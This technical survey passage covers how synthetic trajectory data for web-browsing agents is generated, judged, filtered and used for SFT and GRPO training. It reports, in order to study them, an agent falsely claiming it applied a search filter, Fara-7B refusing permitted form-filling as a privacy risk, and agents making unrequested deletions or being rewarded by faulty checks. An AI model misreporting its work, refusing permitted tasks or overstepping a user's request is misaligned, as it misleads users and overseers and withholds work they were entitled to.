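| Trajectory only | 47.4% | 15.93% |
| Neither | not given | 15.93% |

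The student's percentages correspond to a test of 226 tasks. It completed 11 more tasks with both repairs, two more with task repair alone, and no more with trajectory repair alone. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that each repair depends on the other, although the numbers are small. The teacher's rates may be too high, since GPT-4.1 both generated the data and judged whether the attempts were complete.

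Their results also help explain why Explorer did so badly in Faisal and colleagues' comparison. In Wang and colleagues' version of Explorer, constant refinement changed the task 8.6 times per trajectory, compared with 2.0 times for SynthAgent, and 68.3% of attempts ran out of steps. However, the original Explorer worked on public pages without logins, where the method may be more suitable.

### Does cleaning the data help the student?

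Tang and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3.5-4B, on BrowserForge data at different stages of cleaning and tested each version on Online-Mind2Web:

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Raw trajectories | 24.0% |
| Filtered by rules only | 27.0% |
| Filtered by the judge only | 29.0% |
| Filtered by both | 31.0% |
| Filtered by both, with rewritten reasoning | 33.3% |

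The student model trained on trajectories from up to 200,000 websites did slightly worse than the untrained model until Tang and colleagues removed the failed trajectories from its training data.

How much each stage contributes is less clear. With 300 tasks, a score of 30% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, and most neighbouring rows in the table differ by less than that. The gap between the raw data and the fully cleaned data is 28 tasks, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

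The last row shows the effect of rewriting the teacher's thoughts while leaving its actions unchanged. The thoughts were often long and varied widely in style, so Tang and colleagues had another model, Seed 2.0 Pro, rewrite them in a single format for the 200,000 steps they used in training. This added 2.3 points, about as much as adding a second filter. If the gain is real, a student learns better from consistent explanations, even when the actions are the same.

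### How often judges err

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels for 1,302 trajectories from four models on five benchmarks. The most important measure for training data is precision, the share of accepted trajectories that succeeded. No judge reached 70%, so more than 30% of the trajectories each one accepted were failures. Giving a judge more information didn't always help. One based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot alone and 62.1% when it also had the accessibility tree.

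Those judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones should do better. But precision also depends on the teacher. If the teacher succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts, and the judge accepts a share $\alpha$ of the failures and rejects a share $\beta$ of the successes, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

Rosset and colleagues measured $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for three judges on 106 of Fara-7B's attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks, using outside annotators' labels. One judge was WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built for that benchmark. The last two columns below apply these error rates to 1,000 attempts by a teacher that succeeds half the time.

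| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Trajectories kept | Failures among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | 60% | 12% | 740 | 41% |
| WebJudge | 40% | 12% | 640 | 31% |
| Universal Verifier | 8% | 31% | 385 | 10% |

If the teacher succeeds 80% of the time instead, failures make up 15% of the trajectories that pass the WebVoyager judge, down from 41%. A better teacher therefore offsets much of the judge's leniency. This assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, but a stronger teacher's failures may be harder to spot.

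The Universal Verifier accepted only 1% of failures on another set of 140 trajectories, but Rosset and colleagues had used that set to develop it, so the 8% is a safer estimate. Both numbers are for the outcome verdict, while Awadallah and colleagues filter on the process score. The verifier accepted 20% of the trajectories whose process the outside annotators rated as poor.

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in the simple WebVoyager judge cut the share of failures it accepted on the outside set from 60% to 28%. That is still more than three times the Universal Verifier's rate with GPT-5.2, which supports Rosset and colleagues' view that the design of the judge matters too.

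People also disagree about what counts as success. The outside annotators disagreed with one another on the outcome of 22 of the 106 tasks. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 34 individual verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. Some had clearly missed a mistake, but others may have deferred to a detailed explanation.

This level of checking is expensive. The Universal Verifier made 65 model calls for a typical trajectory with 47 screenshots. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that uses tools to investigate a trajectory and costs roughly ten times as much as a judge that makes a single call. The verifier gives no verdict on a requirement when the recording contains no evidence either way. That is probably the right policy for training data, since a developer can discard the doubtful cases.

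### What a false acceptance teaches

Lù and colleagues found that judges tend to trust the agent. This bias does more harm than random mistakes would. In one example, the user asks the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent puts the right cereal in the cart and stops, but the judge concludes that it made the purchase. In another, the agent repeatedly fails to apply a search filter but writes that it succeeded, and the judge repeats the claim.

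A student trained on the first trajectory learns to stop at the cart, and one trained on the second learns to report work it hasn't done. A larger dataset won't correct this, because the same kinds of failure will keep getting through the filter.

However, many false acceptances are mostly good examples. One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators described an agent that was looking for the cheapest used Porsche within certain limits. It set all the filters correctly but then chose a car that wasn't the cheapest in the list. The annotator had at first given it credit because the search was so methodical. A student model could learn a lot about using filters from this trajectory and pick up only one mistake, at the end. This may partly explain why MolmoWeb performs well even though its developers used the WebVoyager judge, the most lenient of the three.

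Rejecting a good trajectory mainly wastes money. It could also skew the student's training data toward short, easy tasks, because a strict judge has more chances to find fault with a long trajectory.

### What a trajectory costs

A developer pays for the failed attempts as well, so

$$\text{cost per accepted trajectory} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{acceptance rate}}.$$

Pahuja and colleagues made 175,000 attempts at 15 cents each and accepted 94,000 of them (54%), so each successful trajectory cost 28 cents, the figure they report. *AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on synthetic websites, lists Explorer at 15 cents and its own trajectories at 4 cents. Because the 4 cents is the price of a verified trajectory, it should be compared with Explorer's 28 cents per successful trajectory rather than its 15 cents per attempt.

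Pahuja and colleagues took 40,000 of the successful trajectories and removed those with more than two scrolls, so that the student wouldn't learn to scroll too much. About 30,000 remained, which raises the cost from 28 cents per success to about 37 cents per trajectory used for training.

Trajectories also differ in length, and developers usually train on each step as a separate example, so the cost per step is a better guide to value:

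| Dataset | Cents per accepted trajectory | Average steps | Cents per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWebWorld | 4 | 21.9 | 0.2 |
| SynthAgent | 13 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Explorer | 28 | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| ANCHOR (desktop software) | 47 | 17.2 | 2.7 |
| AgentTrek | 55 | 12.1 | 4.5 |
| Mind2Web (human) | 80 to 85 | 7.3 | 11 to 12 |
| Fara-7B | about 100 | 6.9 | 14 |

These comparisons are rough, since the figures come from different years and don't all cover the same expenses. AutoWebWorld is so cheap because a program works out the steps on synthetic sites, and most of its budget went on having a model write the thoughts. Surprisingly, Fara-7B's synthetic steps cost slightly more than Mind2Web's human ones, but the human figure probably leaves out the time researchers spent checking the recordings. Synthetic data is also much faster to produce. Pahuja and colleagues generated their whole dataset in 50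 hours.

A lenient judge makes data look cheaper than it is. At 15 cents per attempt, the 1,000 attempts in the earlier example cost 150 dollars. The WebVoyager judge keeps 740 of them, at 20 cents each, and the Universal Verifier keeps 385, at 39 cents each. The cost per trajectory that actually succeeded is 34 cents with the WebVoyager judge and 43 cents with the Universal Verifier, before the cost of judging. More than half of the WebVoyager judge's apparent saving comes from accepting failures.

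Spending more on each attempt can also lower the cost per completed trajectory. Without task repair, a SynthAgent attempt costs 9 cents, but the teacher completes only 47.4% of attempts, so each completed trajectory costs 19 cents. Task repair raises the cost of an attempt to 13 cents but makes nearly all attempts usable, so each completed trajectory costs about 13 cents.

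## Building synthetic websites that can check the result

A judge has to infer what happened on a website from screenshots, and it often gets this wrong. Developers who build the website themselves can check its database instead. Coding agents can now build such sites for a few dollars each, though some of the sites have broken buttons and some of the checks are wrong.

### What live websites can't offer

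Wu and colleagues give the example of an "Add to cart" button. The page may change after a click, but a screenshot doesn't always show whether the cart holds the right item, quantity and discount. On a live site, that information stays on the shop's servers.

Live sites also block agents and change without notice. *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes 153 website replicas, reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in the team's experiments. It also reports that 22% of WebVoyager tasks were out of date because the sites had changed. A developer who collects training data on live sites will lose attempts for the same reasons.

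A synthetic site also allows the logins and purchases that most pipelines exclude on live sites. After a mistake, the developer can restore the database and try again. Resetting matters most for reinforcement learning, where the student makes many attempts of its own and must start each one from a known state.

### AutoWebWorld: writing the rules before the website

Wu and colleagues begin with a finite-state machine, which lists the conditions a website can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. Each state has two parts:

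$$s = (p, \sigma)$$

Here $p$ is the current page and $\sigma$ holds the values of that page's variables, such as the search text, the filters and the contents of the cart. Every action has a precondition, which determines when it is available, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the variables. The transition function gives the next state:

$$T(s,a) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the precondition fails} \\ (p, \sigma') & \text{if the action stays on the page} \\ (p', \mathrm{Init}(p') \oplus \mathrm{Carry}(\sigma')) & \text{if the action opens page } p' \end{cases}$$

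Here, $\sigma'$ is the set of values after the effects are applied. When a new page opens, its variables take their default values, $\mathrm{Init}(p')$, except where values carry over from the previous page, $\mathrm{Carry}(\sigma')$. Nothing is random, so a program can work out the result of any series of actions without opening a browser.

GPT-5.1 writes the rules in three roles. In the first, it drafts them from a theme and the name of a real site, such as GitHub. In the second, it checks the draft, for example that the user can reach every goal page and that a new search returns to the first page of results. In the third, it fixes any problems, and the draft is checked again until it passes.

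### A shop with three pages

Suppose a shop sells one T-shirt, in small or large. Its product page has two variables: the selected size (none, small or large) and the cart (empty, small or large). The cart page and the confirmation page have only the cart variable, which on the confirmation page records the order. The product page therefore has 3 × 3 = 9 states and the other two pages have three each, for a total of 15.

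| Action | Page | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a size | Product | None | The selected size becomes small or large |
| Add to cart | Product | A size is selected | The cart holds that size, replacing any other |
| Open the cart | Product | None | The cart page opens |
| Go back | Cart | None | The product page opens with no size selected |
| Place the order | Cart | The cart isn't empty | The confirmation page opens |

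AutoWebWorld explores the rules by breadth-first search. The program starts from the first state, tries every available action and notes the states it reaches. It then does the same from each of those, skipping any state it has already found:

| Actions from the start | New states | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Product page, no size selected, cart empty |
| 1 | 3 | Small selected; large selected; empty cart page |
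| 2 | 2 | Small in the cart; large in the cart |
| 3 | 4 | Cart page with either size; product page with one size in the cart and the other selected |
| 4 | 4 | Confirmed order for either size; product page with either size in the cart and none selected |

The search finds 14 of the 15 states. The missing one is a confirmed order for an empty cart, which the precondition rules out.

If the goal is to order a large T-shirt, the search first reaches it after four actions: choosing large, adding the shirt to the cart, opening the cart and placing the order. No shorter path exists, because the search has already covered every path of three actions or fewer.

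Real shops have far more states. Ten on/off filters would multiply the states of a page by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Wu and colleagues keep the search manageable by including only variables that affect the task or what the user can do later, and by limiting path length.

### From a path to a trajectory

The search produces a list of actions, but a student needs screenshots and clicks. Gemini 3 Pro therefore writes a website that follows the rules. The website's code has to use the unique label that the rules give each button and menu. Each action comes with a short list of browser operations. If the shop's sizes are in a dropdown menu, choosing one takes two clicks, so the four-action path becomes five clicks. In one of the paper's examples, 11 actions that set up an automatic email become 15 mouse operations, including one to accept cookies and one to allow access to the user's location.

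A program then replays the path in a browser. It finds each element by its label, clicks its centre and saves the screenshots and coordinates. If an element is missing or a button doesn't work, the program discards the trajectory. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then reads each remaining path and writes an instruction for it, such as "Order the T-shirt in large."

The averages in the earlier cost comparison, 21.9 steps and 4 cents per trajectory, cover all 11,663 trajectories that Wu and colleagues produced on 29 sites. The rules and the websites together cost about $109, or less than $4 per site. Many of the trajectories were near-duplicates that completed the same task by slightly different routes. For training, Wu and colleagues kept one per task, which left 1,215 trajectories with 12,585 steps, or about ten steps each, roughly half the average for the full set. Dividing the whole budget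 of $447 by 1,215 gives 37 cents per distinct trajectory, although removing the duplicates before paying a model to write the thoughts would have saved much of that.

The method guarantees that the path reaches its goal under the rules, but not that the instruction describes the path well. Retroactive labelling has the same weakness. A replay could also miss a page that displays the wrong total, since the rules determine whether the task is complete and the total may not affect any later click.

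### Copying real services with a coding agent

AutoWebWorld's sites run entirely in the browser, without a server. For Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues built six sites, called FaraEnvs, each with a server and a database. They cover email, calendars, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling.

To make a synthetic site, people first record themselves using the real service. A coding agent, GitHub Copilot, turns the recordings into a specification and then a working site, along with a script that fills the database with records that fit a consistent story. The email site, for example, holds the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with project threads and matching calendar invitations. The first version usually has buttons that do nothing and cases it doesn't handle, which the agent fixes over three to five rounds of human review.

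The pipeline saves the database before and after each attempt, a program lists the rows that differ, and a judge model compares the list with the task. If the task is to move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday, the list should contain one changed row, with the new date. If it also contains a deleted invitation, the agent did something the user didn't ask for, even if none of the screenshots show it. For tasks that only ask for information, the pipeline prepares a reference answer in advance.

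A model still makes the final decision for tasks that change data, but bases it on a short, complete list of changes. Awadallah and colleagues consider this judge more accurate than the Universal Verifier, and they prefer a synthetic site whenever one can support the task.

VeriEnv, the system in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026), leaves out the human reviewers. A coding agent receives screenshots of a real site and writes a copy with a database and Python commands for querying it. The agent then tests the copy in a browser and fixes any bugs. This takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 per site on average, including the tasks.

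Each task comes with a program that works out the answer. On a copy of apartments.com, one task is to find the first listing in Columbus, Ohio, when sorted by price, and give its minimum monthly price. The program runs the same search through the Python commands and finds Reed-Hill Apartments. Running it shows the task is possible and gives the correct answer, so a fixed rule can check the agent's response without a judge.

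Full automation has a high failure rate. Chae and colleagues report 149 sites and 7,400 tasks, but their failure analysis covers 136 sites. Of these, 39 didn't work, and they trained on the remaining 97. Many of the failures came from missing startup scripts or problems generating tasks. Others occurred because more than a hundred sites ran on one server and competed for the same network ports. Isolating each site would easily fix this.

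### WebHarbor: replicas with human review

WebHarbor uses much more human labour. Over about five months, 57 contributors produced 153 replicas with 3,518 tasks, covering all the websites in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. Nobody can copy the whole of Amazon, so the tasks determine how much of each site to build:

1. A coding agent explores the live site in a browser and builds a working copy, using the site's own images or similar ones.
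2. People and a language model write tasks that cover the site's main functions.
3. The coding agent attempts each task and adds any missing pages, forms or records.
4. It removes places where a page gives the answer away and adds near misses, which are items that fail exactly one of the task's conditions.
5. It fixes the starting database and confirms that a reset restores it byte for byte.

The fourth step prevents an agent from succeeding by luck. Suppose the user wants a large blue T-shirt for under $20. If the search returns only one item, the agent can choose it without reading the size or the price. If it also returns a blue T-shirt at $25 and another that comes only in small, the agent has to read both the size and the price.

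Reviewers compare each replica with the original, carry out the tasks themselves and send back a list of faults. Each site goes through two or three rounds of one to two hours, so reviewing the whole set probably took 300 to 900 hours. For each task, the reviewers also write a program that can check the answer, the pages visited and the exact changes to the database. The program rejects attempts that alter unrelated records.

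About 32% of WebHarbor's tasks require a login and 36% change stored data, but 65% are still searches for information. WebHarbor found only two explicit requests to log in among AutoWebWorld's 4,322 distinct instructions.

### Recorded and generated pages without a database

Kar and colleagues use two methods for Weblica, neither of which copies a site's database. One replays recorded web traffic. An agent browses a real site while a program saves every browser request and the site's response. The program later answers the same requests from the recording, without an internet connection.

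Requests often contain something that changes at every visit, such as the time or a session code, so the program can't find a match in the recording. Kar and colleagues therefore replay each session once, compare the unmatched requests with the recorded ones, and write rules for the site that ignore the changing parts. They keep a recording only if an agent can complete the task with it offline. This produced 15,600 environments from the InSTA tasks.

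The replay can only return what the browser originally loaded. If the recording agent never opened the library's "Services" menu, the pages it links to are probably missing. The filter also removes tasks that the recording agent couldn't do, which may include those most useful for training the student.

For the other method, Claude Code, a coding agent, writes sites from scratch. Each one combines three things:

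- a skill to practise, such as picking a date or filling in a form
- one of 1,160 categories, such as banking or yoga studios
- one of 961 visual styles

Without the categories and styles, the sites looked too similar. There are 2,810 sites, each with at least ten tasks. The coding agent checks its work by taking screenshots. The sites store data in the browser, such as the contents of a cart, so the student can practise changing it. Kar and colleagues identified the skills by watching an agent attempt the Online-Mind2Web tasks, so the student practises the kinds of action that the benchmark requires, even though it doesn't train on the benchmark's pages.

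Both methods use GPT-4o as a judge, and its judgments matched people's 88% of the time. Using a model as the judge makes it easy to add open-ended tasks, but it gives up one of the main advantages of building the site oneself, which is that the site can check the result directly.

### Imagining the next page

*WebSynthesis* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) generates trajectories without a website. It uses a world model, which is a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on pages and actions from WebArena. The model takes the accessibility tree of the current page and an action, and predicts the accessibility tree of the next page.

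An agent then explores these imagined pages by Monte Carlo tree search, which puts more effort into promising branches. At each page, the agent proposes at least three actions, the world model writes the resulting pages, and GPT-4 scores how well each action serves the task. The program continues from the page with the highest value of

$$U_C = v_C + \epsilon \sqrt{\frac{\ln n_P}{n_C}}.$$

Here $v_C$ is the page's average score, $n_C$ is the number of times the search has visited it, and $n_P$ is the number of visits to the page before it. The constant $\epsilon$ controls how strongly the search favours pages it has rarely visited. If two branches reach the same web address, the program reuses the first version of the page to keep the site consistent.

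The search can freely go back and try many routes from the same point, but the world model makes up the content of the pages. In the library example, it might correctly predict that the Eastgate page has a table of opening hours, but it would have to invent the hours. There is no database to check them against, and GPT-4's score is only an estimate based on an imagined page. Gao and colleagues also warn that errors accumulate over several steps. Training on imagined pages seems acceptable for learning where links tend to lead, but not for learning to report facts correctly.

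### Fidelity, depth and speed

| System | Size | Basis for the pages | Stored data | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWebWorld | 29 sites | A theme and a site's name | In the browser | The rules |
| FaraEnvs | 6 sites | Recordings of people | Database | A judge that reads the database changes, or a reference answer |
| VeriEnv | 149 sites | Screenshots | Database | A program for each task |
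| Weblica, replayed | 15,600 recordings | Real web traffic | Only what was recorded | A judge |
| Weblica, generated | 2,810 sites | A skill, a category and a style | In the browser | A judge |
| WebHarbor | 153 sites | Exploration of the live site | Database | A program for each task |
| WebSynthesis | No sites | A model's predictions | None | GPT-4's scores |

Replaying recorded traffic gives the most faithful pages but leaves agents little freedom to explore. Among sites built by coding agents, WebHarbor's have the most content. By the WebHarbor team's count, they average 37 pages and 1,320 images each, compared with 22 pages and 79 images for AutoWebWorld. AutoWebWorld's version of YouTube has placeholder recommendations, while WebHarbor's has thumbnails that match the videos. The WebHarbor team chose these measures, and the number of images is weak evidence of whether a site works.

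Another way to compare replicas with their originals is to run the same agents on both. Four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on WebHarbor's copies of the WebVoyager sites than on the live ones, but their ranking stayed the same. The scores were probably higher because the copies don't block agents and their tasks aren't outdated, though the copies may also be easier to use.

Wu and colleagues report the opposite for AutoWebWorld. Claude Sonnet 4 completed four of 25 tasks (16%) on two of their sites, compared with 26% of the tasks they used from WebVoyager. They take this as a sign that their sites aren't too easy, but the sample is small, and faulty pages or awkward instructions would also lower the score.

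Reset speed depends on how much there is to restore. Kar and colleagues report that resetting a generated site takes 50 to 150 milliseconds, as does performing an action and capturing the page. An action previously took about 1.5 seconds, and the change made their reinforcement learning 30 to 40% faster overall. WebHarbor takes 6.7 seconds on average to reset and another 4.0 to check the result, but it does each only once per attempt, and an attempt can have dozens of steps.

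### Broken sites and wrong checks

In a pilot study of 26 of its sites, WebHarbor found visual faults in 13, such as images that didn't match their descriptions, and broken or shallow interactions in 14, such as buttons that did nothing. WebHarbor reports that coding agents often overlook these faults, while people notice them easily.

Chae and colleagues had four graduate students test VeriEnv's sites. The students rated the appearance 4.7 out of 5, but search worked only 81% of the time and filters 88%, so screenshots alone would make the sites seem more reliable than they are. Chae and colleagues argue that the gap between synthetic and real environments is much smaller for websites than for robots, as long as the copy faithfully reproduces the original's functions. The search and filter failures suggest that coding agents working alone don't yet make copies that faithful.

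A wrong check can be worse than a broken button, which mainly wastes an attempt, because the agent can be rewarded for a wrong answer. The students found that VeriEnv's checks gave the right verdict for only 76% of tasks, even though a program with fixed rules makes the decision. This is a rough estimate based on about 30 tasks. The most common cause of wrong verdicts was that a reset filled the database with different random data. Reed-Hill Apartments might no longer be the cheapest listing, but the program would still mark it as correct. Chae and colleagues can detect and correct this by running the validation program again after a reset, and WebHarbor avoids it by restoring the same database every time.

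A program can also be too strict. On WebHarbor's 306 test tasks, the programs accepted 86.7% of the attempts by GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model from OpenAI, while a judge built on another OpenAI model accepted 95.4%. Either the judge accepted failed attempts or the programs rejected valid solutions, and the team acknowledges that both can happen. The team also selected these tasks because the two methods mostly agreed on them, so the methods may disagree more on the rest.

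For their own training run, the team used GPT-4.1 as a judge, to match the method of an earlier agent. The results are therefore evidence about the value of the sites, but not of the programs that check them.

### What shortest paths leave out

AutoWebWorld's search has information that the student will never have. Suppose the task is to find the cheapest T-shirt in a larger shop. The program already has the answer, so the shortest path goes straight to that shirt, whereas a person would first sort the list by price or compare several shirts. The model that writes the thoughts afterwards has to invent a reason for the choice, and a student trained on this example may learn to guess.

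Shortest paths also contain no mistakes. In the three-page shop, an agent might add the small T-shirt by accident, notice the error, select large and add that instead, which takes six actions rather than four. The search finds all the states along this route, but the shortest path leaves out the detour. When an agent does the browsing, some of these detours get into the data, although filters such as Fara-1.5's efficiency rating remove many of them.

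Gao and colleagues tested what such examples are worth. Their search tree keeps the failed branches, so they can take a failed step, have GPT-4 write a thought explaining what went wrong, add a "go back" action and continue along the successful branch. They trained the same model on different combinations and tested it on part of WebArena:

| Training trajectories | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Successful paths only | 5.97% |
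| Recovery from mistakes only | 1.49% |
| Both | 9.70% |

The percentages correspond to 8, 2 and 13 tasks out of 134. The model trained only on recoveries tended to go back too soon. The difference between 8 and 13 tasks is small and may partly come from having more data, but it fits the idea that a student model needs to practise recovering from mistakes.

AutoWebWorld's rules would make such examples easy to produce. A program could add the small T-shirt on purpose and then search for the shortest way to order the large one from there. The student would train only on the correction, as with *WebSTAR*'s step filter. Wu and colleagues describe a simpler option, in which the program cuts a trajectory short or attempts an action whose precondition isn't met. That gives the student examples of failure, but not of how to recover from it.

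## Training the model on trajectories

Developers first train the student with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce the thoughts and actions in the filtered trajectories. Some then add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the student attempts tasks itself and learns from the results.

### From a recorded step to a training example

In step 4 of the library trajectory, a cookie notice covers the opening hours and the agent clicks "Reject all". With the recipe that Awadallah and colleagues use for Fara-1.5, this step becomes the following example:

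| Part | Content | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Find out how late the Eastgate branch stays open on Saturdays | No |
| Step 1 | Thought and action, without the screenshot | No |
| Steps 2 and 3 | Screenshots | No |
| Steps 2 and 3 | Thoughts and actions | Yes |
| Step 4 | Screenshot with the cookie notice | No |
| Step 4 | "The notice is covering the hours." Click at (890, 640) | Yes |

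The loss is a number that measures how poorly the model predicts the recorded text, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. A standard way to write it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_k m_k \log \pi_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})}{\sum_k m_k}.$$

Here $x_k$ is the $k$-th token of the example and $x_{<k}$ is everything before it, including the screenshots. The mask $m_k$ is 1 for the thoughts and actions of the last three steps and 0 for everything else. A recorded token adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the model gives it a probability of 0.1.

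Awadallah and colleagues compute the loss only on steps whose screenshots are still in the example. This makes sense, because otherwise the model would be trained to describe pages it hadn't received. Each step of a trajectory gets its own example, so most steps are presumably used as targets three times, first with up to three screenshots available, then up to two, then one.

Click coordinates are also tokens. The loss gives credit only for the recorded digits, so a click at (885, 642) counts as a mismatch even though it would also hit "Reject all". Gupta and colleagues reduce this problem in their grounding data by choosing a random point inside each target, usually near its centre. Over many examples, the model learns that it can click anywhere on a button.

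Training recipes differ in how much browsing history they include and which parts of the model they update. MolmoWeb receives the current screenshot but no earlier ones, along with the page's address and title and a text record of the last ten steps. Gupta and colleagues train the whole model, while Tang and colleagues train only the language part and leave the image encoder unchanged.

### Other data in the mixture

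Developers usually add data that teaches particular skills, such as finding a button or reading a chart. The two best-documented mixtures look like this:

| Data | Fara-1.5 | MolmoWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic trajectories from live websites | 60.0% | 57% |
| Trajectories from synthetic websites | 12.8% | – |
| Form filling and conversations with a user | 12.5% | – |
| Human trajectories | – | 23% |
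| Grounding | 8.8% | 15% |
| Questions about images | 4.9% | 5% |
| Dragging, following instructions and safety | 0.9% | – |

Gupta and colleagues made trajectories 80% of the mixture, although trajectory steps are only 17% of the available examples. They have 2.2 million trajectory steps and 10.5 million examples of grounding and questions about screenshots, the latter mostly generated by programs and models.

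Awadallah and colleagues found that the marked position was wrong in seven out of ten examples in parts of Jedi, a public grounding dataset. They had GPT-5.2 remove examples with wrong positions or ambiguous descriptions. They also found that phrasing grounding examples as goals helps. For example, the instruction "increase the quantity by one" replaces "click on plus", so the model has to work out which icon to click.

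A fairly small addition of form-filling data can fix a specific weakness. Fara-7B refused to fill in nearly every form as a privacy risk, even when the user had supplied the information and given permission to submit it, and it completed none of the test forms of this kind. Awadallah and colleagues recorded 8,505 trajectories on 133 real forms, with a simulated user to answer questions, and a model trained on them completed about 80% of the test forms.

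Both teams tried several mixtures and kept the one that worked best. Gupta and colleagues chose theirs using their evaluation benchmarks, so MolmoWeb's scores on those benchmarks are probably slightly too high.

Awadallah and colleagues start from Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, and go through the data twice in batches of 128 examples. Training the 9-billion-parameter model took about four days on 32 Nvidia B200 GPUs, or roughly 3,100 GPU-hours. The 27-billion-parameter model took about five days on 64 GPUs.

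### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent chooses the right action 95% of the time and any mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, its chance of completing a 20-step task is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

An agent that gets 95% of steps right would complete 70% of seven-step tasks. To complete 80% of 20-step tasks, it would have to get 98.9% of steps right. Because of this compounding error, an agent can do well on individual steps and still fail most long tasks.

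But many mistakes on the web are easy to undo. An agent that opens the wrong branch page can go back. If the error rate is $\varepsilon$ and the agent recovers from a share $r$ of its mistakes, the chance of completing $n$ steps becomes roughly

$$\big(1 - \varepsilon(1-r)\big)^n.$$

| Share of mistakes the agent recovers from | Chance of completing a 20-step task |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 60% |
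| Four in five | 82% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |

For this agent, learning to undo four mistakes in five is worth as much as cutting the error rate from 5% to 1%. (The formula ignores the extra steps that a recovery takes, which lower the figures slightly.)

The assumption that mistakes are independent probably overestimates how well a model trained only by SFT performs. After a mistake, the model is often on a page its teacher would never have opened, so its training examples help less and another mistake becomes more likely.

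The evidence from real runs fits this account but doesn't prove it. Awadallah and colleagues found that success falls as attempts get longer, for all three sizes of Fara-1.5. But harder tasks also take more steps, and an agent that is stuck often keeps going until it reaches the limit. Very short attempts tend to fail as well, because the agent answers too soon.

Running each task several times helps to distinguish tasks the model fails by chance from tasks it can't do. With four attempts per task, MolmoWeb's larger model succeeded at least once on 60.5% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 35.3% for a single attempt. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, four attempts would have reached about 82%. Chance therefore explains many of the failures, but there are also many tasks that the model fails consistently. Gupta and colleagues take the gain as a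 sign that RL might help, since the model can already do many of the tasks some of the time.

### Agents that repeat themselves

When a web agent gets stuck, it often does the same thing again. Tang and colleagues sorted 100 Online-Mind2Web attempts by their 4-billion-parameter BrowserForge model into these categories:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Clicked the same spot at least four times with no effect | 29 |
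| Went back at least three times | 22 |
| Ended with at least five scrolls in a row | 20 |
| Finished or gave an answer | 11 |
| Met a block on automated visitors | 9 |
| Ran out of steps without one of these patterns | 8 |
| Took no action | 1 |

Repeated clicking, going back and scrolling together account for 71% of the attempts. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't notice when an action has had no effect.

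The 11 completed attempts are hard to reconcile with the 33.3% success rate that Tang and colleagues report for the same model on the same benchmark. A random sample of 100 of the 300 tasks should contain about 33 successes, give or take four, and the number of completed attempts could be higher still, because an agent can also finish with a wrong answer. The difference is much too large to be chance. Tang and colleagues used a priority rule to place each attempt in one category, so they may have counted some successful attempts with several backward steps as loops. The automatic judge may also have accepted attempts as successful when the agent never gave an answer. The 71% is therefore good evidence that repetition is common, but not a reliable estimate of how often it makes a task fail.

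Web agents can get stuck repeating an action partly because of how the harness picks the model's output. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. If the agent clicks a button and the page doesn't change, the next input is nearly identical, so greedy decoding will often produce the same click. Random sampling sometimes picks a less likely token, which can break the loop.

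In Gupta and colleagues' tests on WebVoyager, MolmoWeb completed 61.4% of tasks with greedy decoding, 67.4% when it sampled from the 20 most likely tokens, and 68.5% with nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, here 80%. The seven-point gain from nucleus sampling is large compared with the gains from many changes to training data. But sampling doesn't teach the model to notice that a button doesn't work. If the model gives the same click a probability above 80%, nucleus sampling will repeat it just as greedy decoding does.

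### Learning from scored attempts

RL lets the student practise on the pages where its own mistakes lead. Several recent web agents use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same task with one another. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, describe a version for agents that work from screenshots:

1. The model attempts a task several times, using random sampling so that the attempts differ.
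2. A judge or a program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The algorithm works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group's average.
4. It changes the weights so that the thoughts and actions in better attempts become more likely, and those in worse attempts less likely.

The comparison in the third step is the group-relative advantage. For attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$, it is

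$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Suppose the agent tries the library task five times and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.4) / 0.49 = 1.22 and each failure has one of −0.82. Other results give these values:

| Successes out of five | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
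|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

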